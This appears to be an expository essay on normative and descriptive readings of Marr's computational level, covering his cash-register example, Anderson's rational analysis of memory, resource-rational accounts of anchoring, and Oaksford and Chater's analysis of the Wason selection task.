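# Normative and Descriptive Readings of the Computational Level

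## Marr's computational level and its two readings

Cognitive scientists who want to explain how people see, remember or reason often begin by asking what problem a person has to solve, without reference to the brain. They then specify, usually in mathematics, which answer goes with which input. David Marr (1945–1980), a British neuroscientist who worked on vision at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called such an account a computational theory, and his successors speak of the "computational level". They disagree about what a theory at that level states. On the descriptive reading, it states the input–output function that the system actually computes, such as which depth the visual system assigns to a given pair of images. On the normative reading, it states the best solution to the system's problem, and researchers explain or judge the system's behaviour by comparing it with that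 solution. The two readings can use the same equations, but a wrong answer from the system refutes the theory only on the descriptive reading.

Marr (1982) set out the computational level in *Vision*. He had seen computer scientists test new methods for finding edges in pictures by running them on some images and looking at the results. None of them tried to prove which method was optimal, and Marr thought they could not have done so, because nobody had yet formulated what an edge-finder was supposed to do. He proposed separating what a system computes from how it computes it. Theorists could then show, he wrote, that the computation "is optimal in some sense or is guaranteed to function correctly". Much of the later disagreement depends on whether readers emphasize optimality or correct functioning.

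Marr held that one has to understand an information-processing machine at three levels. The computational level, the most abstract, covers what the machine does and why. At the level of representation and algorithm, the theorist picks a format for the inputs and outputs, such as binary or Arabic numerals, and a procedure that turns one into the other. The implementation level covers the machine's physical parts, such as transistors, neurons or the wooden pieces of a children's construction set in a noughts-and-crosses computer that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built. The levels constrain one another only loosely, since many algorithms can compute the same function and many materials can run the same algorithm. Marr thought the computational level mattered most. He compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone, because one needs aerodynamics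 to make sense of feathers.

Because the levels are only loosely connected, an experiment can refute an algorithm without refuting the computational theory above it. In 1976, Marr and his colleague Tomaso Poggio proposed an algorithm for matching the images in the two eyes, but experiments on human observers persuaded them that the brain does not use it. They replaced the algorithm in 1979 and left their computational theory unchanged. This raises the question of what evidence would refute the theory.

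### The cash register

Marr's worked example is a supermarket cash register. What it does is addition, a mapping from pairs of numbers to single numbers: (3, 4) goes to 7, whatever numerals the machine uses. Why it adds, and does not multiply, is a separate question. Marr answered it with rules that shoppers intuitively feel to be right. If x ⊕ y stands for the bill on two items priced x and y, the rules are these:

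- Buying nothing costs nothing, and adding nothing to a purchase leaves its price alone: x ⊕ 0 = x.
- The order in which goods reach the cashier makes no difference: x ⊕ y = y ⊕ x.
- Sorting the goods into piles and paying for each pile separately makes no difference: (x ⊕ y) ⊕ z = x ⊕ (y ⊕ z).
- Buying an item and returning it for a refund leaves a total of zero: x ⊕ (−x) = 0.

According to Marr, it is a mathematical theorem that these conditions define addition, which is therefore the appropriate computation.

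No theorem shows that these four rules define addition, because other operations satisfy them too. Suppose a shop combines prices by the rule x ⊕ y = ∛(x³ + y³). Adding an item priced at zero changes nothing, since ∛(x³ + 0) = x. The order and grouping of items don't matter, because the total is always the cube root of the sum of the cubed prices. A refund is recorded as −x, whose cube cancels x³, so buying an item and returning it comes to zero. Yet under this rule, items at 2 and 3 dollars come to ∛35, or about 3.27 dollars, and eight items at a dollar each come to 2 dollars.

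The cube root is only one of many examples. Suppose we relabel the prices, add them, and then undo the relabelling. The result obeys all four rules for any one-to-one relabelling of the numbers that keeps zero in place and sends −x to the negative of whatever it sends x to. Restricting prices to whole cents does not rule out these alternatives, because whole numbers can be relabelled too. For example, if the relabelling swaps 1 with 2 and −1 with −2 and leaves all other numbers unchanged, two one-cent sweets cost four cents.

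One more requirement makes addition the only possible operation. If the shop raises the price of an item by some amount t, the bill should rise by t, so that (x + t) ⊕ y = (x ⊕ y) + t. Setting x = 0 and using the rule that buying nothing costs nothing gives t ⊕ y = y + t. Marr's other three rules therefore follow from the extra requirement and the zero rule.

Marr's conclusion that cash registers should add still stands, but his argument needs another premise, which any shopper would accept. His rules leave a great deal of freedom, although they sound as if they leave none. A reader who already knows that cash registers add supplies the missing premise without noticing.

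Marr's rules for the cash register can be read as describing what the machine does or as stating what it ought to do. He put the word "should" in every rule, and he took the rules from what people feel to be appropriate. The two readings differ when a faulty register charges twice for the last item, so that the order of the goods affects the total. If the rules are descriptions, they are false of this register, and its computational theory is some odd function that double-counts. If they are norms, the theory still holds and the register needs repair. Most people would have it repaired, but a cash register, unlike a retina, has a maker and an owner with a purpose in mind.

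A philosophical paper, *Externalism and Marr's Theory of Vision*, treats the rules as part of the explanation of how the register adds successfully and reliably. That is hard to accept as an explanation of the mechanism, since the fairness of a bill has no effect on the gears. The rules can, however, explain why an engineer built an adding machine and why shops keep it.

Marr's examples from language and perception also support both readings. He considered Chomsky's grammar a true computational theory because it specifies what the syntactic decomposition of an English sentence *should* be. In his example from perception, a straight stick looks bent when it is half under water. Marr said that human vision usually delivers a true description of what is there, and that evolution has made it allow for disturbances such as changing light but not for refraction by water. On the descriptive reading,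 a theory of human vision has to include the bend in its output, whereas on the normative reading the right output is a straight stick and human vision gets it wrong. Marr's remark combines the two readings, since he judges the output by its truth and then explains the failure by what evolution provided.

### Suited to the world, or best

Shagrir and Bechtel, in *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, review three philosophical accounts of what Marr meant by the computational level. Many writers take it to specify the task, which the lower levels then explain. Frances Egan takes it to specify a mathematical function and nothing else. She can cite Marr's formula for the retina's filtering, which he called a precise specification of what the retina does. Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver take it to be a sketch of a mechanism, with the parts still to be filled in. Shagrir and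 Bechtel object that all three accounts neglect the "why".

Their main example is the matching problem that Marr and Poggio worked on. An object's image falls on slightly different places in the two retinas, and the visual system uses this difference, called disparity, to work out depth. First it has to match each spot in the left image with the right spot in the other. Four identical dots in each eye allow 16 pairings, of which 4 are correct. The "what" is a pairing function that meets two conditions: a dot in one image matches at most one dot in the other, and disparity varies smoothly almost everywhere. These conditions can't be derived from the images alone. They work because a point on a surface is in one place at a time, and because matter forms cohesive objects whose surfaces are mostly smooth. In a world of spiky objects, the same function would produce useless pairings.

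On this view, the "why" shows that the function is appropriate to the environment. Shagrir (2010), in *Marr on computational-level theories*, had already proposed that it is appropriate because relations among the representing cells resemble relations among the things they represent. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, give an example from eye movements. A network in the brainstem receives signals for the eye's velocity and must output signals for its position. The distance an eye travels is the integral of its velocity over time, and the network likewise integrates its input. If it computed a different function, such as factorisation, the eyes would end up pointing the wrong way.

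Requiring a computation to be appropriate is weaker than requiring it to be the best. Shagrir and Bechtel say that the "why" need not show the computation to be optimal; a rule of thumb is enough if it exploits some real regularity. Marr's housefly is an example. Its tracking system has built-in settings that intercept another fly a few inches away but would fail on an elephant at a hundred yards, and Marr saw no need to prove that no fly could do better. This weaker standard has less predictive power, because a problem often has a single best solution, which a theorist can work out before looking at the animal, while many solutions may be good enough. Even the two matching conditions do not always determine a single solution, because in a regular pattern such as wallpaper, shifting every match by one step can still satisfy both.

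Bechtel and Shagrir use the distinction to separate Marr from the Bayesian modellers who cite him. Marr's theories characterise the function that the system actually computes, allowing for idealisation, whereas the Bayesians characterise the function that it *should* compute and assume that the system approximates it.

In *The Algorithmic Level Is the Bridge Between Computation and Brain*, the psychologist Bradley Love (2015) argues that the computational level originally meant an abstract description of the problem, such as which decision people will make for which stimulus. As Bayesian explanations spread, he writes, researchers "repurposed" it as the optimal input–output function under some set of assumptions. He thinks they too often assume rationality instead of testing it. When a rational account fails, they can revise the assumptions about the environment or the goal until the account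 fits. He also doubts that such models have much to do with natural selection, which works from the existing gene pool and is constrained by energy and time.

The claim that Marr's computational level was "repurposed" is partly accurate. Marr mentioned optimality as one thing a computational theory might establish. The expectation that a computational theory would always establish optimality came later.

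Frank (2015) discusses the journal issue containing Love's article in *Marr's attacks and more*. He thinks critics confuse computational-level analysis with rational analysis, John Anderson's method of predicting behaviour by assuming it is optimally adapted to a goal, an environment and limited resources. Frank, a psychologist who models how infants learn language, uses Bayesian inference to study the learner's task, but he denies that this commits him to assuming that learners are optimal. He follows the "ideal observer" approach from perception research, in which a model makes the best possible use of the available information. Researchers compare the model's output with what people do, and reject its assumptions if the two don't match.

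He also describes investigating why people had failed to learn certain patterns in artificial languages. To find out whether memory was the only cause, he let them replay the material as often as they liked, or gave them the sentences on index cards. Some patterns then became easy, but others stayed hard for many learners even with all the material in front of them, so memory could not fully explain the failures. This tested why people fall short of an ideal without assuming that they reach it.

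Ten years on, both readings are in common use, often without comment. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, define the computational level by the abstract problem a system solves and "what the ideal solution looks like". They caution that Bayes' rule can either specify the optimal solution to a problem or be a hypothesis about the steps people go through, and that we cannot tell which applies just from behaviour that agrees with the rule. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, a report on whether AI systems could be conscious, identify Marr's computational level with the input–output function, "what the system does". On their account, two programs are equivalent at this level if they compute the same function.

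Suppose a program for sorting names always misplaces the last one. Under Chandaria and colleagues' criterion, it computes a different function from a correct sorter, so it gets a different computational-level description. Griffiths and colleagues could give both programs the same computational-level description and treat the faulty one as a worse approximation to it. The contrast is imperfect, because Chandaria and colleagues also call the computational level the system's goal, and a program that misplaces a name can still have sorting as its goal.

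Some theories described as computational-level also leave out the "why" altogether. Psycholinguists use the surprisal of a word, the negative logarithm of its probability in context, to predict how long people take to read it. Many call this a computational-level theory and take the probabilities from language models. In *surprisal is Not a Theory*, Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) object that Marr asked for the goal of a computation, the reason it is appropriate and the logic of the strategy, and that a number from a black box provides none of these. Their experiments show that three language models (GPT-2, Pythia and RoBERTa) compute their probabilities differently across their layers. By itself, this is weak evidence against a computational-level theory, and a weaker objection than the missing "why", because Marr expected many algorithms to share one function.

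### What "optimal" means, and what it claims

The circuit that positions the eye has one right answer for each input, so the appropriate function is also the best one. With images, memories and half-heard sentences, the same evidence fits several states of the world, so every possible function makes some errors. Calling one function best means weighing its errors against those of the others. Most of the theorists in this dispute use probability to weigh these errors.

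A forager finds a mushroom with white spots. In her wood, one mushroom in ten is poisonous. Of the poisonous ones, 80 per cent have spots, and of the edible ones, 20 per cent do. The *prior* is the probability of each hypothesis before the present evidence, here 0.1 for poisonous and 0.9 for edible. The *likelihood* is the probability of the evidence if a given hypothesis is true, here 0.8 for poisonous and 0.2 for edible. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for poisonous and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for edible. The *posterior* is the probability of each hypothesis after the evidence. The two posterior probabilities must sum to one, so she divides each product by their total, 0.26, and gets about 0.31 for poisonous and 0.69 for edible.

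Whether she should eat it also depends on a *loss function*, a rule that says how bad each error is (a utility function is the same thing with the sign reversed). If eating a poisonous mushroom and leaving a good one both have a loss of 1, eating has an expected loss of 0.31 and leaving has 0.69, so she should eat it. If eating a poisonous one has a loss of 100 instead, the expected loss of eating is about 31, and she should leave it. A choice is *Bayes-optimal* if it has the lowest expected loss for a given prior, likelihood and loss function. Different priors and loss functions can make the same choice optimal. For example, a forager who thinks both errors equally bad, but believes that more than a fifth of the mushrooms are poisonous, will also leave the spotted ones. An onlooker who sees only that she leaves them cannot tell whether she has a high loss for poisoning or a high prior probability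 of poison. If the onlooker can choose the prior or the loss function after seeing what she does, he can call her optimal either way.

A researcher who does call her optimal might mean only that, for given frequencies and costs, her choices of what to eat and what to leave match the calculated optimum. A record of those choices can confirm or refute this.

A stronger claim is that she behaves as she does *because* it is optimal, meaning that poisoning, experience or instruction has eliminated the worse ways of choosing. A good match does not establish this, because someone who finds white spots ugly would leave the same mushrooms. The claim needs evidence about how the habit arose or about what happens when conditions change, such as whether a forager who learns by experience starts picking spotted mushrooms after she moves to a wood where they are harmless.

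The optimum may instead be only a benchmark for measuring her performance, with no suggestion that she reaches it. Only an error in the calculation or a wrong account of her task can refute a benchmark, not her mistakes. Frank's ideal observer starts out as a benchmark, but once researchers reject its assumptions because people perform differently, they are using it as a hypothesis about what people do. Shifts like this, from setting a benchmark to claiming that people match it, and then to claiming that they behave as they do because it is optimal, are much of what critics have in mind when they accuse Bayesian modellers of telling just-so stories.

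Four questions help identify which claim a theorist is making, whether the subject is human memory or a trained neural network. What input–output function does the theorist say the system computes? By what standard is that function optimal, and who set the standard? Which of the prior, the likelihood and the loss did the theorist fix before seeing the behaviour? What result would have counted against the claim?

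In Marr's cash register example, the function is addition. The standard is a fair bill, which Marr set by consulting a shopper's intuitions. He already knew that cash registers add when he wrote down his rules. He mentions no result that would count against his account, but a total of $3.27 for items priced at $2 and $3 would, as long as nobody was allowed to dismiss it as a malfunction.

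## Anderson's rational analysis of memory

In the late 1980s the psychologist John R. Anderson extended Marr's approach from vision to memory. He had spent 15 years on cognitive architectures, which are computer models of the mind's permanent machinery. Rival architectures could often reproduce the same experimental results, so he came to think that those results were weak evidence of what is inside the head. In *The Place of Cognitive Architectures in a Rational Analysis*, Anderson (1988) took Marr's basic point to be that if there is an optimal way to use the available information, the system will use it, though Marr's own account of the housefly had not required optimal use of information.

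Anderson proposed a "principle of rationality", that the cognitive system always operates to optimise the adaptation of behaviour. He treated it as an empirical hypothesis and proposed to judge it by how well theories that assume it predict what people do. He did not want to base the principle on natural selection, because evolution often fails to optimise.

### The six steps

Rational analysis has six steps, which apply to memory as follows:

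1. *Specify the goals of the cognitive system.* Memory should supply the facts that a person needs at the moment, without wasting effort on the others.
2. *Model the environment to which the system is adapted.* For memory, this means describing how the past uses of a fact predict whether a person will need it now.
3. *Make minimal assumptions about the cost of computation.* Anderson assumes only that considering a memory costs something.
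4. *Derive the optimal behaviour from the first three steps.* The result is a rule for which memories to consider first and when to stop.
5. *Compare the predictions with published experiments.* Psychologists had studied practice and forgetting since Hermann Ebbinghaus published his experiments in 1885.
6. *If the predictions are off, repeat the process.* The theorist revises the goals, the environment or the costs and derives the behaviour again.

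Anderson located the theory in the first three steps. They describe no mechanism and mostly concern things outside the head, so researchers can in principle check them without looking at the behaviour the theory explains. These checks matter because the sixth step allows a theorist to change any assumption that gives the wrong answer. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, psychologists have since analysed reasoning, curiosity and the rough sense of number in the same way. Other researchers have begun to analyse the errors of language models this way too.

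### When to stop searching

Anderson thought it was wrong to compare human memory with a computer's, next to which it looks slow and unreliable. He likened it instead to a library catalogue. When a reader searches a catalogue for "home run", she doesn't specify exactly which file she wants, so the best any catalogue can do is rank the files by the probability that she wants each one.

The corresponding quantity for memory is the *need probability*, p, the probability that a person needs a particular memory now. Let G be the gain from retrieving a needed memory, and C the cost of considering a memory. The optimal search considers memories in descending order of need probability and stops at the first one for which pG is less than C, since the remaining memories are even less likely to be needed. In his 1988 version, Anderson weighed the cost of missing a needed memory against the cost of retrieving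 a useless one. Rearranging this comparison gives the same rule, with G equal to the sum of the two costs.

Suppose a man is meeting his friend Ruth at the station. Retrieving a useful fact about her is worth 20 and considering a fact costs 1, so he should stop searching once p, the probability that a fact will be useful, falls below 0.05. His memory holds four facts about her: she has moved to Leeds (p = 0.40), she has a new dog (0.15), she hates coriander (0.04), and her former landlord had an unusual name (0.005). Multiplying each probability by 20 gives expected gains of 8, 3, 0.8 and 0.1, so he should recall the move and the dog and then stop. Occasionally the coriander will matter and he will seem forgetful, but searching that far every time would cost him more than it gained.

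The need probability depends on a memory's history and on the present context, and Anderson combined the two with Bayes' rule. The history supplies the prior, and each cue in the context supplies a ratio of likelihoods:

odds of need, given history and cues = odds given history × P(cue | needed) / P(cue | not needed) × the same ratio for each further cue

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. For the coriander, the odds given history are 0.04 / 0.96, or 1 to 24. That evening the man plans dinner. Suppose planning a meal is 24 times as probable when he needs the coriander fact as when he does not. The odds rise to 1 to 1, p becomes 0.5, and the expected gain becomes 10, so he should remember the fact in the kitchen. Multiplying the ratios for several cues assumes that the cues are independent. Anderson used this assumption as an approximation,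 without claiming that cues are independent or that people treat them as independent.

The context part of the formula explains a result that Anderson had earlier attributed to a mechanism. People who have learned several facts about a lawyer take longer to recognise any one of them, such as "The lawyer is in the park." In his architecture, ACT*, a fixed amount of activation spreads from the concept "lawyer", so each fact receives less when there are more of them. On the rational analysis, if there are n facts about the lawyer, a mention of him gives each fact a probability of about 1/n. The probability of each fact usually falls as the number of facts rises, but in an experiment published in 1976 Anderson had varied them separately by testing some facts more often than others. Speed of recognition followed the probability. He knew this result long before he devised the rational analysis,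 so it was not a prediction, but the opposite result would have contradicted the analysis.

### Headlines, parents and electronic mail

To predict the effects of practice and forgetting, Anderson also needed to know how a memory's history affects its need probability. He thought it nearly impossible to measure this directly by following people around and recording which facts they use, so he borrowed a model of library loans from Q. L. Burrell. In that model, books differ in how desirable they are, their desirability declines with age, and readers borrow them at random at a rate that depends on their current desirability. A book's probability of being on loan tomorrow therefore rises in proportion to its past loans and falls as time passes. Anderson proposed that the same is true of all systems for retrieving information, including human memory. At this point the claim rested on an analogy,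 since the pattern of library loans might be quite different from the pattern in which people need their memories.

Anderson and Schooler, in *Reflections of the Environment in Memory*, replaced the analogy with measurements in 1991. They first had to say which curves the environment should match. Ebbinghaus had learned lists of nonsense syllables and measured how much effort he saved when he relearned them after delays of between 20 minutes and 31 days. Many psychologists had expected forgetting to be exponential, like radioactive decay, with a constant fraction of what remains disappearing in each unit of time. Ebbinghaus's data fit a power function much better:

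savings = 47.56 × T^(−0.126), with T in hours and savings in per cent

This formula gives savings of about 48 per cent after one hour, 32 per cent after a day and 21 per cent after 31 days. If forgetting had continued exponentially at the first day's rate, less than 1 per cent would have remained after two weeks. The effect of practice also follows a power function, with each further day reducing the effort of relearning by less than the day before.

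Anderson and Schooler then looked at three records of events that require people to remember something. When a word appears in a *New York Times* headline, readers have to recall what it refers to in order to decide whether to read the article. When a parent says a word to a child, the child has to retrieve its meaning. When Anderson received an electronic message, he had to recall something about its sender. They took windows of 100 days and calculated how often an item with a given history appeared on day 101. For speech, they used utterances instead of days. "Reagan", for example, appeared on 52 days of one window. The proportion of all items with 52 appearances that appeared again on day 101 estimates the need probability of a memory with 52 recent uses.

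| Record | One demand on memory | Probability of need, for an item present in a share F of the last 100 | How the odds of need fall with time T since last use |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* headlines, 1986–87 | A word in a headline | 1.00 × F | T^(−0.73) |
| Speech to children | A word in an utterance | 0.76 × F | T^(−0.77) |
| Anderson's electronic mail, 1985–89 | A message from a sender | 0.90 × F | T^(−0.83) |

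A word that had been in the headlines on 20 of the last 100 days had a 20 per cent chance of appearing the next day. A word in 20 of the last 100 utterances to a child had about a 15 per cent chance of being in the next one. In all three records, the odds of need fell with time as a power function, not an exponential one. A delay ten times as long reduced the odds to between 15 and 19 per cent of their earlier value.

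Anderson and Schooler also looked for the spacing effect, which had been harder for theories of memory to explain. In a 1976 experiment by Glenberg, people who studied an item twice did better on an early test if the two study sessions had been close together, but better on a much later test if the sessions had been further apart. Forgetting alone cannot explain the second result, because spreading the sessions out makes the first one older. Anderson and Schooler selected headline words that had appeared exactly twice in 100 days and found the same reversal in how likely the words were to reappear. They found it again in speech and mail. A name that appears twice in one week and then disappears probably belongs to a story that has ended, whereas a name that appears twice, two months apart, is more likely to come back. They wrote that no earlier theory had adequately accounted for practice,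 forgetting and spacing together.

### How close the match is

The curves from the three records have the same shape as the memory curves but differ in steepness. The odds of need in the records fall with exponents of 0.73 to 0.83, while Ebbinghaus's savings fall with an exponent of 0.126. Anderson and Schooler expected such differences because need odds affect behaviour only indirectly. They assumed that a few memories have high need odds and a great many have low ones, so that the number with odds above q is proportional to 1/q^(k−1), where k describes how unequal the distribution is. A search in order of need has to pass all of those memories before it reaches one with odds q, so if k is 2, halving the odds doubles the retrieval time. For any k above 1, a power function in need gives a power function in retrieval time, but the exponent depends on k. A similar argument covers the odds of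 recalling something at all. The data could have contradicted the shapes of the curves, but they barely constrained the exponents.

Anderson and Schooler also propose a formula for the strength of a memory. Each past exposure adds an amount that fades as a power function, and it fades faster if the exposure came soon after the previous one. The formula reproduces Glenberg's reversal and the forgetting curves of another experiment, but they chose its basic decay rate to fit each set of results, using 0.125 for the first and 1.5 for the second. They also called its exact form "a bit arbitrary". The counts from newspapers and mail are therefore better evidence for the rational analysis than the formula's fit.

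Anderson and Schooler knew the shape of the memory curves before they collected their data, since Ebbinghaus had published his a century earlier. They also chose their own samples, which were newspaper headlines, parents' speech to children, and Anderson's email. Still, they could not change what the *Times* had printed in 1986, and three rather different records agreed. It would have counted against the analysis if the odds of needing an item had fallen exponentially with time, or if words with widely spaced appearances had never been the more likely ones to return.

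Anderson and Schooler went further and claimed that memory has its structure *because* the environment has its structure, though they conceded that someone could still call the match a coincidence. The influence may also run partly the other way. People tend to write headlines about what they remember and send messages to people they have not forgotten, so human memory may have produced some of the pattern in these records. Parents' speech to children has the same problem.

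Anderson and Schooler held that the workings of memory, whatever they are, parallel a correct statistical inference. They did not claim that the brain calculates need probabilities. This is an *as-if interpretation*, which uses a Bayesian model to predict behaviour without assuming that anything inside the system corresponds to the model's prior or likelihood. Anderson later moved closer to a claim about mechanism. He used the rational analysis to decide how ACT-R, the successor to his earlier architecture, computes the strength of each memory, so a function he had derived as the optimum became part of a hypothesis about what the mind computes.

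### Later tests

A theory that explains old experiments is more convincing if it also predicts new ones. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia, Schooler and Anderson predicted in 1997 how a word's recency and context would combine to affect people's success at completing it from a fragment.

The early records were too small to give exact numbers for memory experiments, so *The environmental basis of memory* (2023), by Anderson, Schooler and three colleagues, examined words in Twitter messages and Reddit comments. The two collections had very similar statistics, which also agreed with those of the earlier records. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the larger data sets led the researchers to change their model and make precise predictions for further experiments. The general pattern held in data that nobody could have anticipated in 1991, although the 1991 formula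 had to be changed. In a follow-up from February 2026, Anderson and colleagues used social media data to predict memory performance with what Omnicuris' *Environmental patterns predict memory performance*, a summary on a medical-education site, calls the "reciprocal square-root law". A reciprocal square root is a power function with an exponent of minus one half.

None of these studies changes the environment to see whether memory changes with it. Cao, Afrasiabi and Austerweil, in *How does modern life affect memory retrieval*, suggest a way to approach that question. If technology has made topics come and go faster, a memory adapted to its surroundings should adjust to the faster rate, and old and new headlines could be used to measure the change in pace. A matching change in how people forget would support the causal claim much better than another pair of similar curves. It would also help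 show whether memory adapts within a lifetime or only over generations, which Anderson's principle leaves open.

### Simon's objection

Herbert Simon, Anderson's colleague at Carnegie Mellon, doubted that optimality explained much in such theories. In *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?* (1992), he compared a perfectly adaptable mind to a gelatin dessert, whose shape can be predicted from the mould but not from the properties of gelatin. If people were like that, he argued, psychologists could stop running experiments and just study environments. He cited Anderson's models as reflecting some of this view.

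Simon replied that working out an optimum requires knowing much more than the environment. One also needs to know the person's goals and their relative importance, the options she knows about, her means of finding new ones, and the limits of her memory and calculation. He called these "side conditions" and argued that an optimising theory's predictions depend on them as much as on the assumption of optimality. We can't use a book on nutritionally optimal diets to predict what a good cook in Singapore will serve tonight if we don't know her recipes or what is in her refrigerator. Simon added that once we know these things, we can usually predict the meal by assuming only that she looks for something good enough, which he called "satisficing", and that assuming she finds the best meal adds very little.

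Anderson and Schooler had already answered an earlier version of the objection. Simon had claimed that the predictions of the model of library loans came from auxiliary assumptions about the environment. They replied that the predictions directly reflect the structure of the environment, and that the formal model had obscured this. In 1991 they replaced their assumptions about how demands on memory recur with counts.

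Anderson and Schooler's counts address Simon's objection only for the second of the six steps. They still assumed a purpose for memory, retrieval in order of need, and a rule for converting the odds of need into response times or errors. The counts also don't rule out satisficing, because a memory that keeps recent and frequent items fairly accessible, without ranking them in the best possible way, could produce much the same curves. To distinguish the two, researchers would need a case in which the best ranking and a merely good one lead to different behaviour.

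### Putting a price on thinking

The cost C hardly matters to Anderson's results on forgetting. It determines how far down the list a search goes, but the odds of need fall as a power function of time whatever its value. The cost of thinking matters much more for other kinds of behaviour, and later researchers made it part of what they optimise.

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian (1995) supplied much of the theory in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. A perfectly rational agent would always choose the best action, but no real machine can do the necessary calculations in time. Russell and Subramanian therefore asked which *program* is best for a given machine. A program is *bounded optimal* if no other program the machine can run has a higher expected utility in the machine's environment. One of their examples is a mail-sorting machine with a deadline for each letter.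 A careful program that reads almost every address correctly is useless if it finishes after the deadline, so a cruder program may be bounded optimal. On a faster machine, the careful program may be bounded optimal instead.

The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths (2020) apply this idea to people in *Resource-rational analysis*. They start, as Anderson did, with the problem that a person has to solve. Then they specify a set of algorithms that the mind might be able to run, and look for the one with the largest value of

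expected utility of the result − expected cost of the computation

Resource-rational analysis is rational analysis that takes the effort of computation into account when working out the optimal behaviour. If a slightly wrong answer saves enough effort, giving that answer is optimal and no longer counts as an error. This kind of optimum is much easier to defend as a description of what people do.

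*The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues, 2018) applies the method to a well-known bias. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had described this bias in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and asked what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 when it stopped at 65. People's estimates stayed too close to the starting number, or anchor, even though they could see that it came from a wheel.

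In the account by Lieder and colleagues, a person starts at the anchor and makes a series of small random adjustments, tending to keep those that lead to more plausible values. Statisticians use the same procedure to draw samples from a probability distribution. If it runs for long enough, the anchor no longer affects the result. The first few adjustments remove most of the bias and later ones remove less and less, but each takes about as much time as the one before. At some point, the reduction in bias is no longer worth the time another adjustment would take, so it is optimal to stop even though some bias remains.

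In a simplified version with invented numbers, an anchor is 40 points from the best estimate, and each adjustment halves the remaining distance, so successive adjustments remove 20, 10, 5 and 2.5 points of error. If making one adjustment is as bad as 4 points of error, the person should adjust three times and stop with an error of 5 points. If it is as bad as 8 points, she should stop after two adjustments, with an error of 10.

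### Can a cost excuse any bias?

Suppose she stops after a single adjustment and is 20 points out. A theorist can say that each adjustment must carry a penalty between 10 and 20, which makes stopping there optimal. If she had made five adjustments, the theorist could have inferred a much lower penalty. Some penalty makes any number of adjustments optimal. Simon's complaint applies more strongly here than it did to memory, because the penalty now determines the size of the error, and nobody can measure it from records such as old newspapers. This is a form of *trivial rationalizability*, the fact that any behaviour is optimal under some beliefs and goals if the theorist is free to choose them.

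A theorist who can set the cost freely still cannot explain every bias if the rest of the model stays fixed. In the simplified example, no cost can explain why someone would overshoot the best estimate, or why her error would grow when she took more time. But the theorist also chooses the set of algorithms, and if he can replace that too when the model fails, an experiment can refute little.

Experimenters can respond by controlling the costs themselves. In *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2018) taught people what they needed to know for a set of numerical estimates, then varied the penalties for taking time and for being wrong. People adjusted less when the penalty for time was higher and more when the penalty for errors was higher, whether they had generated the anchor themselves or been given it. Earlier studies had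 left this result in doubt. Tversky and Kahneman had found that paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect of the wheel, and Epley and Gilovich (2005), in *When effortful thinking influences judgmental anchoring*, found that payment helped only with anchors people generated themselves.

These experiments show that people respond to costs in the right direction. They are weaker evidence that people stop at the *best* point, since someone who merely tries harder when more is at stake would also adjust further. To test whether people stop at the best point, researchers need to estimate the size of the cost or limitation from something other than the behaviour they are testing.

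Howes, Lewis and Vera (2009) describe an approach that reduces this freedom. They specify the limits of a person's cognitive architecture and the payoffs of the task, calculate the expected payoff of each available strategy, and predict that people will use the best ones, rather than choosing a strategy to fit the data. Dimov, Anderson and Betts (2024), whose work the Open Encyclopedia describes, measured how precisely individual players could move in simple tasks. They then predicted differences in how the same people played a fast-paced video game by assuming that each player made the best choices for their level of precision. If a clumsy player had used a strategy suited to a precise one, the researchers could not have explained it by changing their estimate of her precision, because they had already measured it.

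## The selection task and the choice of a norm

Psychologists had no agreed standard of correct forgetting when Anderson proposed one, but they already judged deductive reasoning by formal logic, and most people seemed to fall far short of it. The best-known evidence came from the *selection task*, which the British psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1966. An experimenter lays out four cards showing A, K, 2 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The experimenter states a rule: if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. The participant has to say which cards he must turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

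Only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks the rule. The A might have an odd number on its back and the 7 might have a vowel, so the logically correct answer is to turn over the A and the 7. Turning over the 2 can't reveal a violation, because the rule also allows consonants to have even numbers. Psychologists write the rule as "if p, then q" and call the A, K, 2 and 7 the p, not-p, q and not-q cards.

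In results that Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird published in 1970, only 4 per cent of people chose p and not-q. The most common answers were p and q (46 per cent) and p alone (33 per cent). Oaksford and Chater (1994), in *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection*, pooled 34 versions of the task with 845 participants and found that 89 per cent chose p, 62 per cent q, 25 per cent not-q and 16 per cent not-p. Karl Popper's view that scientists should test a law by trying to falsify it had inspired Wason, who concluded that people are illogical and therefore irrational. Oaksford and Chater applied Anderson's six steps to the same choices and concluded that they may be rational.

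### Choosing the most informative card

In Oaksford and Chater's model, a person compares two hypotheses. On the dependence hypothesis, every p is a q. On the independence hypothesis, p and q have nothing to do with each other. She chooses the cards that she expects to reduce her uncertainty most. If she gives the dependence hypothesis a probability of h, her uncertainty in bits is

−h log₂ h − (1 − h) log₂ (1 − h)

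This is 1 bit when the two hypotheses are equally probable and 0 when she is sure of either. Since she can't see the back of a card, she has to average over what she might find there:

expected information gain = uncertainty now − the sum, over possible results, of P(result) × uncertainty after that result

Oaksford and Chater give the everyday example of the hypothesis that eating tripe makes people sick. An investigator can question someone who has eaten tripe (p), has not eaten it (not-p), feels sick (q) or feels well (not-q). Suppose she starts with even odds that the hypothesis is true, one person in ten eats tripe (P(p) = 0.1), and one in five people who don't eat it feels sick (P(q given not-p) = 0.2).

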